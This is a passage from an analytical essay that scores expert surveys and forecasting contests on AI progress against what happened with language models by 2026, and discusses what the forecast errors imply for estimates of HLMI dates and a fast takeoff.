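It is harder to tell whether the research milestone has been met. A machine must routinely think of and prove, without help, theorems that top journals would publish. In 2016 the headline forecast was 2059, and respondents gave a 10% chance by 2026. Grace and colleagues report that the headline forecast in the 2023 survey was still 22 years away, around 2045. AI systems have become far better at mathematics since then, so Alexander's verdict of "unmet" may no longer be right. If the milestone were judged met in 2026, the 2016 forecast would be 33 years too late.

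### The ten-year chances come due

Levermore had to leave out the answers given as probabilities, which reached their deadline in the summer of 2026, ten years after the survey. For ten of the language milestones, the median probability of success by then ranged from 1% for the bestseller to 65% for transcription.

Together, these probabilities imply that machines would reach about four of the ten milestones. On the earliest defensible dates they had reached eight, and on the strict dates three, if questions with no definite answer count as met in June 2026. The Brier score is almost the same in both cases, at 0.24 and 0.25, because most of the forecasts were close to 50%, and a 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not the milestone is met. This is the only reason the disputes about verdicts matter much less here than in Levermore's scoring. Answering 50% to all ten questions would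 have scored about as well.

### The language milestones as of October 2026

The next table combines the forecasts and dates from the preceding sections. It omits the task of learning a language from subtitled films, because the only verdicts on it date from 2023.

| Milestone | 2016 headline | 2016 raw median | 2022 raw median | Earliest defensible date | Strict date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | Start of 2026 | Mid-2023 | Mid-2025 | November 2022 | March 2023 |
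| Amateur translation | Mid-2024 | Mid-2023 | Mid-2027 | March 2018 | June 2024 |
| Newly discovered language | Start of 2033 | Mid-2036 | Mid-2032 | Open | Open |
| Factoid questions | August 2023 | Mid-2021 | Start of 2027 | September 2024 | Open |
| Open-ended questions | March 2026 | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | December 2021 | Open |
| Questions with no definite answer | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 | Mid-2032 | December 2021 | June 2026 at the latest |
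| Telephone banking | August 2024 | Mid-2022 | Mid-2027 | February 2024 | Open |
| Transcription | March 2024 | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | November 2023 | Open |
| Reading aloud | May 2025 | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | May 2022 | Open |
| Bestselling novel | 2049 | 2046 | Mid-2032 | Open | Open |

The table below shows the forecast errors for the eight milestones with at least one date. Each cell gives how many years too late the forecast was, measured first against the earliest defensible date and then against the strict date. A minus sign means the forecast was too early. "So far" means the forecast date has passed but there is no strict date yet, so the error is still growing.

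| Milestone | 2016 headline | 2016 raw median | 2022 raw median |
|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | 3.1 / 2.8 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 2.6 / 2.3 |
| Amateur translation | 6.2 / −0.1 | 5.2 / −1.1 | 9.3 / 3.0 |
| Factoid questions | −1.1 / −3.1 so far | −3.3 / −5.3 so far | 2.3 / not due |
| Open-ended questions | 4.3 / −0.5 so far | 4.5 / −0.3 so far | 5.6 / not due |
| Questions with no definite answer | 4.5 / 0.0 | 4.5 / 0.0 | 10.6 / 6.1 |
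| Telephone banking | 0.5 / −2.1 so far | −1.7 / −4.3 so far | 3.4 / not due |
| Transcription | 0.4 / −2.5 so far | 2.6 / −0.3 so far | 3.7 / not due |
| Reading aloud | 3.1 / −1.3 so far | 4.1 / −0.3 so far | 5.2 / not due |

Measured against the earliest defensible date for each milestone, the average absolute error was 2.9 years for the 2016 headline forecasts, 3.3 years for the 2016 raw medians and 5.3 years for the 2022 raw medians. The 2022 respondents were six years closer to the events, but their forecasts missed by more and were always too late. The 2016 forecasts were also mostly too late, with factoid questions a clear exception.

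By the strict dates, the 2016 headline forecast was too late for the essay and almost exactly right for translation and for questions with no definite answer. For the other five milestones, the forecast date has passed without a test that covers the full wording. Judged strictly, the 2016 experts therefore seem to have expected too much too soon, although lenient judging of the same eight milestones makes them look too cautious.

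For the three milestones with strict dates, the 2022 forecasts were two to six years too late, while the 2016 raw medians missed by about a year at most. The other five 2022 forecasts are for dates between the start and the middle of 2027. They could still prove more accurate than the 2016 ones, but a system passing a test in 2027 would not be enough to make them right, because a milestone is dated by when the system that can do the task appeared, not by when it was tested. If researchers ran the missing tests in 2027 and a model from 2025 passed, the 2022 forecasts would be about two years too late.

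## Why the 2022 forecasts missed, and whether other forecasters did better

The 2016 raw medians were closer than the 2022 forecasts to the earliest defensible dates for the language milestones, even though the 2022 respondents had six more years of progress to look at.

The misses have five plausible explanations, and several could be true at once. Respondents may give a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. They may make up answers on the spot. They may not know what systems outside their own specialty can already do, or they may read the wording more strictly than the graders did. Or language models may have improved so abruptly that hardly anyone could have predicted when it would happen. Comparing the survey with forecasts of AI progress made for money or a public score helps separate these explanations, because those forecasters had a reason to think harder and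 often had a precise number to forecast.

### A wait that sounds right

Alexander suggests that respondents pick a number of years from the present rather than a particular date. He bases this on Platt's Law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of transformative AI always fall about thirty years after they are made. Thirty years is soon enough to interest the listener and late enough that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. For a narrow task, five or ten years might serve the same purpose by signalling that the problem is hard and that the people working on it are competent.

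Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. Alexander describes this as about halfway between sticking to the same date and always giving the same wait, which would have moved the date six years later.

Few tasks moved by about three years, though. Of the fifteen tasks with a median wait of exactly ten years in 2016, eight had a median wait of exactly five years in 2022, which makes the forecast date one year later, and three still had a wait of exactly ten, which makes it six years later. People who answer in fives and tens are unlikely to produce a shift between one and six years, so the three-year median is partly an effect of rounding.

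Respondents did take some account of progress. By Alexander's figures, the expected wait shortened for 25 of the 32 tasks, stayed the same for five and lengthened for two (poker, and Go with limited practice). Forecasts shifted faster after ChatGPT's release. According to Grace and colleagues, the average date was a year earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey, whereas a constant wait would have made it more than a year later.

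The habit is real, but it explains only part of the miss. If the dates had not slipped after 2016, the average error on the language milestones would have been 3.3 years instead of 5.3, counting each milestone as met on the earliest defensible date. Alexander argues that respondents sorted tasks into near, middling and distant in much the same way in both surveys. This did no harm in 2016, when the middling tasks really were years away, but by 2022 some were months away and others were already done.

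### Made up on the spot

In the 2016 survey, people who answered in years gave a median of ten years for an even chance that a machine could write a song good enough for the American top forty. People who answered in probabilities gave this a median chance of 27.5% within ten years, according to AI Impacts' report on that survey. If both groups had held the same firm belief, the median chance would have been 50%. Alexander found a similar mismatch on sorting images into new classes, where people gave even odds by 2020 under one form of the question and by 2026 under the other.

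He compares this to a 2010 opinion poll in which more people supported gays serving in the military than supported homosexuals doing so. People without a settled opinion come up with one when asked, and small differences in wording can change it.

The mismatch was still there in 2023, when each milestone and occupation had far more answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw data. For the job of shop assistant, the median person who answered in probabilities gave a 50% chance that machines could do it by 2043, while about 85% of those who answered in years put their 50% date at 2043 or earlier. For HLMI, the median person answering in years gave a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median person answering in probabilities gave 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40.

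These inconsistencies are large enough that no single forecast year from any of the surveys is reliable. But they don't explain well why the 2022 forecasts did worse than the 2016 ones, because the 2016 answers were just as inconsistent. Also, if respondents made up their answers, they should err in both directions, and many of the errors should cancel in a large group. Grace and colleagues made a similar argument in 2017, when they listed the gains from combining many people's predictions as a reason to expect some foresight from AI experts.

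Made-up answers could still have contributed in a less direct way. A respondent with no firm view has to give some answer, and "five years" is an easy one.

### How much the curves and averages move the dates

Another possible cause of the misses is the processing that turns each person's three answers into a published date. Adamczewski rebuilt the analysis of the 2023 survey and changed its processing choices one at a time.

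When Adamczewski replaced the organisers' gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three of a respondent's points, the combined forecast barely moved, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. In the worst 15% or so of cases, the gamma curve matches two of the points and largely misses the third. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

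The method of averaging matters more. Adamczewski used the median of everyone's probabilities instead of the organisers' mean. The median is lower than the mean for early years, when a minority of respondents who think the event is quite likely pull the mean up. It is higher for later years, when a minority who think the event may never happen pull the mean down.

Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, but the alternatives also have problems. If years are averaged, one answer of "a million years" dominates the result. Averaging probabilities barely reflects how extreme a low forecast is. Forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%. If the lower forecast is 0.1% instead, the average is still about 5%, though that forecaster thinks the event is a tenth as likely.

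| Method, 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' method, HLMI only | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Adamczewski's method, HLMI and full automation pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Most of the 26-year difference in the middle column comes from pooling two questions that respondents answer very differently. Adamczewski reports that his settings give nearly the same 50% date as the organisers' for HLMI alone. The averaging method mainly shifts the early and late ends of the forecast.

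None of this can have caused the 2022 miss, because Alexander graded that survey on raw medians.

### What other people's systems could do

Alexander points out that many respondents had built a vision program or helped a robot arm assemble cars. The survey assigned each person milestones at random, so a typical respondent was estimating dates for tasks that other people worked on. This is the most natural explanation for why the 2022 group forecast 2027 for a poker win that had already happened in 2019.

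In April 2022, two months before ESPAI opened, Google published a paper on PaLM, a language model much like GPT-3 but trained with far more computing power. Its results suggested that scaling laws, the regular relationships that link a model's performance to its size and training, still held. On Metaculus, the forecast date for a general AI system moved much earlier that month. One user wrote that Google could now improve its scores on language benchmarks just by adding more chips. The milestone dates that ESPAI respondents gave show little sign that they had drawn the same conclusion.

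Not knowing the state of the art caused smaller errors in 2016. Someone who hadn't followed speech recognition or question answering could say "ten years" and be roughly right, because those fields were some way from the goal. The same ignorance produces a large error when a field is moving quickly. But it can't explain the errors on tasks that ChatGPT first managed after the survey closed, because no finished system existed for respondents to overlook.

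A direct test would compare respondents who work on language with the rest, task by task. The 2023 survey, with about 250 answers per task, is probably large enough for that.

### Strict readers and lenient graders

Levermore and Alexander both credited ChatGPT with answering easily googled questions better than an expert who has internet access. A respondent who read that wording strictly in 2022 might well have said 2027, and nobody has yet shown that this was wrong. The same goes for open-ended questions, telephone banking, transcription and reading aloud. As of October 2026, none of the five milestones has an established date under a strict reading. The median forecasts in the 2022 survey were four and a half years for easily googled questions (2026.5 in Alexander's table) and five years for the other four, and counted from that summer, none of those periods has ended. The apparent miss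 on these milestones could come entirely from respondents reading the wording strictly and graders applying it leniently.

Even by strict criteria, AI met the milestones for the essay, ordinary translation and questions with no definite answer between two and six years earlier than forecast in 2022.

The organisers used the same wording in 2016 and 2022, so strict interpretation can explain why the second survey did worse only if respondents became stricter in between. They may have, since by 2022 most had probably used speech recognition on a phone and seen it fail, and people who know a system's faults tend to picture the hard cases. This is a guess, though. Benchmarks offer a cleaner test because a percentage score leaves forecasters little to interpret.

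### Steinhardt's contest, 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to how accurate their probabilities are. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other two were about images and video. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

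| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

Both results on the text benchmarks fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, while the two vision results fell inside. Looking less than four years ahead, the forecasters had expected a score of 52% on MATH in June 2025, but a model scored 50% in June 2022, three years early. Steinhardt had initially found even the forecasters' numbers surprisingly bold.

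The MATH result came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google released on the day the forecast came due. The previous record was about 7%. If the forecast had come due a day earlier, its 12.7% would have been too high, and the contest would have become an example of over-optimism about language models. The forecasters had reasonable grounds for expecting slow progress until Google released Minerva.

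Steinhardt concedes that the payments were small. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for 60 to 70 people over four years, or about $80 each. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter on some questions. But he had separately paid Samotsvety, the team with the strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no such limit. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

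Steinhardt thought the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. His evidence was informal. For example, at least one person had told his group that the MATH benchmark was pointless because models had no hope of solving it.

### The second year, and a change of mind

He made his own forecasts for the next round. On 17 July 2022, in the middle of the ESPAI survey period, he published probability ranges for June 2023, which he later compared with other people's in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

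The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, from GPT-4, at the 66th percentile. The Metaculus community made very similar forecasts on the same date as Steinhardt and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH about right but missed badly on MMLU, where their median was 72.5% when Steinhardt made his forecast.

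Steinhardt based his forecasts on past trends and a list of ways the next models might improve, such as greater size and better methods of getting a model to write out its reasoning. Most of these improvements happened. He forgot that larger models would also train on more data, and another omission or two might easily have made his forecasts less accurate. He also acknowledges that two benchmarks over one year is a small sample.

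The comparison is still useful because ESPAI respondents and Metaculus users answered in the same weeks, with the same published papers available. The people who had followed those papers closely made well-calibrated one-year forecasts about language models.

### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them specialists in AI, biology, climate or nuclear weapons and the rest superforecasters. They forecast alone, then debated in groups of only specialists or only superforecasters, and then debated in mixed groups before forecasting again. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

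By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had come due. The institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions. QuALITY is a reading test with questions about long passages.

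| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions. The long-text reading test surprised them least, and the specialists gave its result nearly even odds. Mathematics surprised them most, and it had also surprised the 2016 survey respondents.

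The specialists' lead over the superforecasters is some evidence that knowing the field helps, though part of the lead came from a single paper, which introduced Minerva. In the first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' range for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, although Minerva had just scored 50.3%. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to foresee Minerva, though they may also have run out of time. The AI specialists had probably heard of Minerva and did not make the same mistake.

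However, specialists may be more optimistic about their own fields, a bias that happened to help them in forecasting AI. On two of the tournament's climate technology questions, they were more optimistic than superforecasters but less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

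The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

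Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, which suit such rules. A forecast of no change would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks. The success of trend extrapolation recalls the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues, who thought AI progress might be predictable because measured performance in several areas had followed regular trends, though milestones such as writing a good school essay had no measured trend to follow.

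The institute has since set up an ongoing panel of experts who forecast AI progress. In 2026 it said recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so experts still seem to be erring in the same direction well after ChatGPT's release.

### Metaculus on AI and on everything else

Metaculus, whose users did well on MATH and MMLU, has a more mixed record on AI as a whole. Alexander cites figures that the forecaster Vasco Grilo collected on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with those from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points on all the questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. Alexander calls the advantage on AI about half as big, but by these figures it is about 70% as big. The AI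 questions may also have been harder.

Metaculus forecasts of distant dates have been volatile. The forecast for the easier of the site's two main questions on general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about 15 years, and fell again around the time of PaLM. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly moved it. Some of that volatility looks like overreaction, but it also shows that these forecasters recognized the importance of larger language models before ChatGPT made it obvious.

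Forecasters have underestimated some measures of AI progress and overestimated others. A review by Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, found that forecasts of benchmark scores had been too low, while forecasts of computing power and the number of research papers had been too high. Forecasts of economic indicators were slightly high, by an amount that could be chance. The underestimates are mostly of how well models do on tests, so any general rule that AI arrives sooner than people expect needs exceptions.

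### Forecasts for the end of 2025

When the AI Digest ran its survey about 2025, forecasters had already seen ChatGPT, GPT-4 and their successors. The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, recruited 421 people through social media and its newsletter and ranked them by accuracy. Most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than ESPAI respondents do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

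| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real programming problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
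| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks. It was about 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 too low on OSWorld and 20 too low on Cybench. Some who guessed low on Cybench had expected companies not to publish high scores, because such scores would suggest that a model could carry out cyberattacks. The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 had raised the record to 24% by the time the organisers updated the figures shown to respondents.

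None of these questions is about language in the way the ESPAI milestones are, but the models involved are all descended from language models. Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate, so the group's success was not just lucky optimism.

The largest miss was on revenue, which was nearly twice the forecast. Respondents started from a figure for OpenAI that was several months old. Epoch AI calculates that even with an up-to-date starting point of $6.4 billion and the fastest growth that many respondents assumed, the forecast would have reached only $19.2 billion. The median respondent overestimated public concern, expecting about three times the actual level.

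Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models during the year. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much a model could help a novice with biology.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster who knows the subject very well revisits predictions made in mid-January about the year ahead. One was about the length of software task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model can complete half the time. By early March, it already looked clearly too conservative. The forecaster had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In the summer, the forecaster decided that this prediction had failed too, but found on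 closer inspection that its wording made the verdict more ambiguous.

### Which explanations survive

Haste can't fully explain the 2022 miss. The superforecasters in the tournament had rewards for accuracy, dozens of hours and people to argue with, and they still gave about a 10% chance to what language models went on to do. A strict reading of the wording can't explain their error either, because they were forecasting exact scores. Strict reading may still account for the five milestones that have no strict date yet, and haste probably made the survey answers more uneven.

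Steinhardt changed his mind about experts for a related reason. In 2022 he had judged them by hallway conversations, but a year later he was using formal forecasts with a small reward attached, and the experts looked better than the generalists. He now thinks experts can forecast well with some training and the right incentives. He adds that selection may explain some of the difference, because the experts who volunteer a forecast are likely to be the ones who follow the question.

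These comparisons suggest that ignorance of recent work explains the misses better than haste does. The AI Digest gave its respondents the current score beside each benchmark question, and several hundred volunteers came close on most of them. ESPAI respondents were given no such figure and often seem not to have known it. Current performance is harder to summarise for an essay than for an exam, but the ESPAI organisers could list the best system they know of for each task. This would make the results less comparable with those from 2016, but it would show how much of the error comes from missing information.

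The remaining explanation, that scaling surprised forecasters, is the strongest of the five for forecasts made before 2022. It fits the errors in Steinhardt's first contest, which were large on text and small on vision, and the cluster of milestones that arrived with ChatGPT and GPT-4. It is less convincing for forecasts made in the summer of 2022, when Metaculus users and Steinhardt had enough public evidence to forecast a year ahead quite well. They were forecasting scores on known tests, though, and nobody had similar trend data for predicting when a chat program would write an essay that satisfied a history teacher.

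Some people knew results that had not been published. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's results that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. ESPAI defines a feasible task by what the best-resourced laboratories could do within a year, but in the summer of 2022 most respondents could see only what those laboratories had published.

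## What the errors suggest about forecasts of takeoff

The ESPAI organisers also asked respondents what would happen after HLMI. Nobody can score those answers yet, because machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people. The milestone forecasts are the only ones in the surveys with much of a track record, but their errors could justify raising the takeoff forecasts, lowering them or leaving them unchanged, depending on which errors one uses.

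### What respondents expected after HLMI

Each person who reached this part of the survey answered one of three questions. One asked how likely it was that an argument for an intelligence explosion was "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that within five years this loop could make progress more than ten times as fast.

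For the other two questions, respondents assumed that HLMI existed. Some estimated the chance that technological improvement would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years and within thirty years. Others estimated the chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within the same periods.

The 2016 figures in the table come from Grace and colleagues, and the later ones come from AI Impacts. The first three rows are shares of respondents, and the rest are median probabilities.

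| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion argument likely or quite likely to be correct | 29% | 33% | 29% |
| About an even chance | 21% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely or quite unlikely | 50% | 46% | 47% |
| Much faster technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Much faster technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
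| Vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Only one of the four medians changed in seven years. The fourth survey, from December 2024, produced new dates for HLMI, but Portfolio's article on it reports no answers about takeoff.

People who rated the argument for an intelligence explosion were split almost evenly, while people who forecast the two years after HLMI gave one a low chance. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the argument is only that the loop "could" cause an intelligence explosion, and within five years rather than two. If the chance of much faster progress rose at a steady rate between the second and the thirtieth year, it would be about 26% after five years, still well below "about even".

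The answers behind the 10% figure also varied widely. In 2016 the middle half of them ranged from 1% to 25%, and the middle half of the answers about much faster technological progress ranged from 5% to 50%. In 2023 each question had only about 300 respondents.

The wording of the last question makes 10% look even lower. The organisers explained "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine that did every job only slightly better than people, at a thousandth of the cost, would count. Software often gets much cheaper soon after it first works, so a respondent who noticed the second half of the definition should probably have given a higher probability than someone who pictured a superhuman mind. Nobody knows how most respondents read it.

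### Dates for HLMI and for full automation

The dates moved much more than the takeoff answers did.

| Survey | HLMI, even odds by | Full automation of labor, even odds by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Sources differ on some of these dates. AI Impacts gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey, and the later paper by Grace and colleagues gives 2136 for full automation in the 2016 survey. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio, which reports that the organisers analysed 1,580 responses.

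The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. A change in how people answered doesn't explain the jump. Respondents who give probabilities always give later dates, but in 2023 even they put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample. The 2019 survey, which used a slightly looser definition, found no sign that forecasts had already begun to move closer. Its respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2060. Zhang and colleagues also asked a small group from the 2016 survey again, and their forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that could be due to chance.

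Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap between HLMI and full automation. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job made up of those tasks. But the organisers asked for the two dates in different ways. Before forecasting full automation, respondents estimated dates for four occupations and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have drawn their attention to the hardest cases.

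The gap also conflicts with the takeoff answers. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of HLMI. Counting from 2047, that means by 2077, almost forty years before the date for machines that are merely better and cheaper at every occupation. Different people answered the two questions, but a field with one consistent view would not give both answers. Adamczewski found that the HLMI dates had received far more attention than the later ones, so most readers have seen only the dates that make a takeoff look near.

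### The job of AI researcher

The argument for an intelligence explosion starts from AI systems doing the research that improves AI, so the date for automating the job of AI researcher may matter more for takeoff than the date for HLMI. In 2016 the organisers published the following dates, grouped by where respondents took their first degree.

| Region of first degree | Surgeon | AI researcher | Full automation of labor |
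|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2062 | 2096 | 2147 |
| North America | 2057 | 2140 | 2185 |
| Asia | 2047 | 2125 | 2120 |

In every region, the AI researchers surveyed expected machines to replace surgeons decades before replacing AI researchers. Those with Asian degrees put the automation of AI researchers five years after full automation, which is impossible, since full automation includes AI researchers. All three dates for automating AI researchers are at least 35 years later than the 2016 forecast for HLMI, although a machine that can do every task can do AI research.

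Grace and colleagues report that the forecast date for automating the job of AI researcher was earlier in the newer surveys than in 2016, while the dates for truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons were later. In their ranking of forecasts by how far they moved between 2022 and 2023, the AI researcher forecast falls between HLMI, which moved 13 years, and full automation, which moved 48.

Respondents in 2023 also forecast some pieces of the job, and they expected these much sooner than the whole. They gave at least even odds that a machine could fine-tune a language model without help by 2028. Replicating a machine-learning paper appears on a chart of near-term tasks that ends in the 2030s, while the whole job appears on one that runs past 2100. A gap of many decades is hard to defend when the same group had just moved the job's date by more than 13 years, though it is reasonable to think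 that the last few pieces of a job are far harder than the rest.

### Reasons to raise the estimate

The simplest argument for a higher chance of fast takeoff is that experts forecast language milestones too late, then moved their HLMI forecast 13 years earlier after seeing from ChatGPT what they had missed. On this view, experts underrate AI until they see a product that does more than they expected, so they are probably also underrating what AI will do after HLMI.

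The first of this argument's two premises is that experts underrate AI in general, and the record supports it only in part. The 2022 forecasts for language were all too late by the earliest defensible dates, but the 2016 forecasts missed in both directions, and several of them were too early by the strict dates. The change in the HLMI forecast from 2060 to 2047 shows that respondents changed their minds, not that the earlier forecast was wrong. HLMI has not arrived, so 2047 could turn out to be the worse forecast.

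The second premise is that people who predict an ability too late will also misjudge what follows it. That requires the two errors to share a cause. One candidate is a habit of assuming that progress will continue at its present pace, which would make people late on milestones and also sceptical about any sudden acceleration. This is plausible, but the milestone record can't confirm that the habit affected the takeoff answers. There is better evidence for two other causes of the late predictions. Respondents seem not to have known the latest results in other people's fields, and the gains from larger language models surprised almost everyone. These causes don't carry over to takeoff, because neither concerns how fast AI would improve if AI systems were doing the research.

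A narrower argument is stronger. It depends on the order in which the experts expected machines to master tasks, rather than on how late their forecasts were. They put AI research near the end. If they are bad at ordering tasks, machines may do most AI research long before they can do every other job, and the feedback loop could begin years ahead of HLMI. This argument requires only that the order be unreliable, and the record supports that fairly well. The order in the 2022 forecasts had almost no relation to the order of events. For the 2016 survey, Alexander's and Levermore's grading put simple Python code ahead of its forecast date. The largest errors were in competition mathematics, which is closer to research than folding laundry is.

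The main objection is that AI researchers know their own job, so ignorance of other fields can't explain a mistake about it. They may have been right that choosing a good question is much harder than answering a set one. But people in most occupations can list reasons a machine couldn't replace them, and respondents had no similar list for surgeons. No milestone in the 2016 survey tested this, so the record doesn't show whether respondents' forecasts about their own job reflected expertise or self-regard.

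### Reasons to leave it alone

Respondents could be wrong about the date of HLMI and still be right to give a fast takeoff a 10% chance. This defence of the 10% treats the date of HLMI and the speed of what follows as separate questions, just as a geologist could misdate a volcano's next eruption by 20 years and still be right that its eruptions usually last a week. The respondents' answers fit this view, since their forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023 while the chance they gave to a fast takeoff did not change.

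The medians of 10%, 20% and 80% may instead be stable because they are round numbers, which people without a settled view might choose in any year. Grace and colleagues report that only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

The defenders can also point to errors in the other direction. The 2016 forecasts for folding laundry and for several games had already proved too early when Alexander graded them in 2023. This is good evidence against moving all the forecasts earlier to correct for pessimism, but it complicates the takeoff question. HLMI includes surgery, house wiring and every other physical task, so slow progress in robotics delays HLMI. It delays AI research much less, because most of that work happens at a computer. If capable robots arrive later, AI systems could spend more years improving AI before the "two years after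 HLMI" begin.

In that case the 10% covers the wrong interval, because an explosion could start and largely finish before HLMI. By the time machines could do the last physical job, they might have been far ahead of people in every office job for a decade. The late arrival of capable robots is therefore a reason not to change the forecast date for HLMI, but it makes the 10% less useful as an estimate of the chance that AI progress will ever become explosive.

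### Reasons to lower it

ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached several language milestones within a few months, and no intelligence explosion followed. A sceptic might treat this as a failed prediction, arguing that if writing, coding and answering questions are a large part of intelligence, and machines now do them, the long-predicted acceleration should be visible by now.

This would count against the explosion argument only if the argument predicted an explosion at that point, and it doesn't. It predicts one once AI systems do "nearly all research and development". Writing a good essay on whaling, or a sorting function for a human programmer, doesn't meet that condition. People did the research behind ChatGPT. The language milestones tested how soon machines would acquire certain skills, so they are not evidence about a feedback loop that had not begun.

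The sceptic has a better point about how unevenly the abilities arrived. Machines passed blind marking by teachers in 2022, yet in 2026 nobody has shown that they can write a whole novel that holds its readers. Each ability had a part that stayed difficult, such as keeping a plot together or serving an annoyed bank customer. If AI research has such a part too, people will still be involved and will slow it down. The record is a reason to doubt that AI research will be fully automated soon, but it doesn't show how large the difficult part would be, or how much it would matter once machines had done everything else.

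### An example with two separate errors

A small calculation shows how the two kinds of error differ. Let *H* be the chance of HLMI by a certain year, and *q* the chance of a fast takeoff, in which machines become vastly better than people within two years of HLMI. If *q* doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives, the chance that HLMI arrives by that year and a fast takeoff follows is *H* × *q*.

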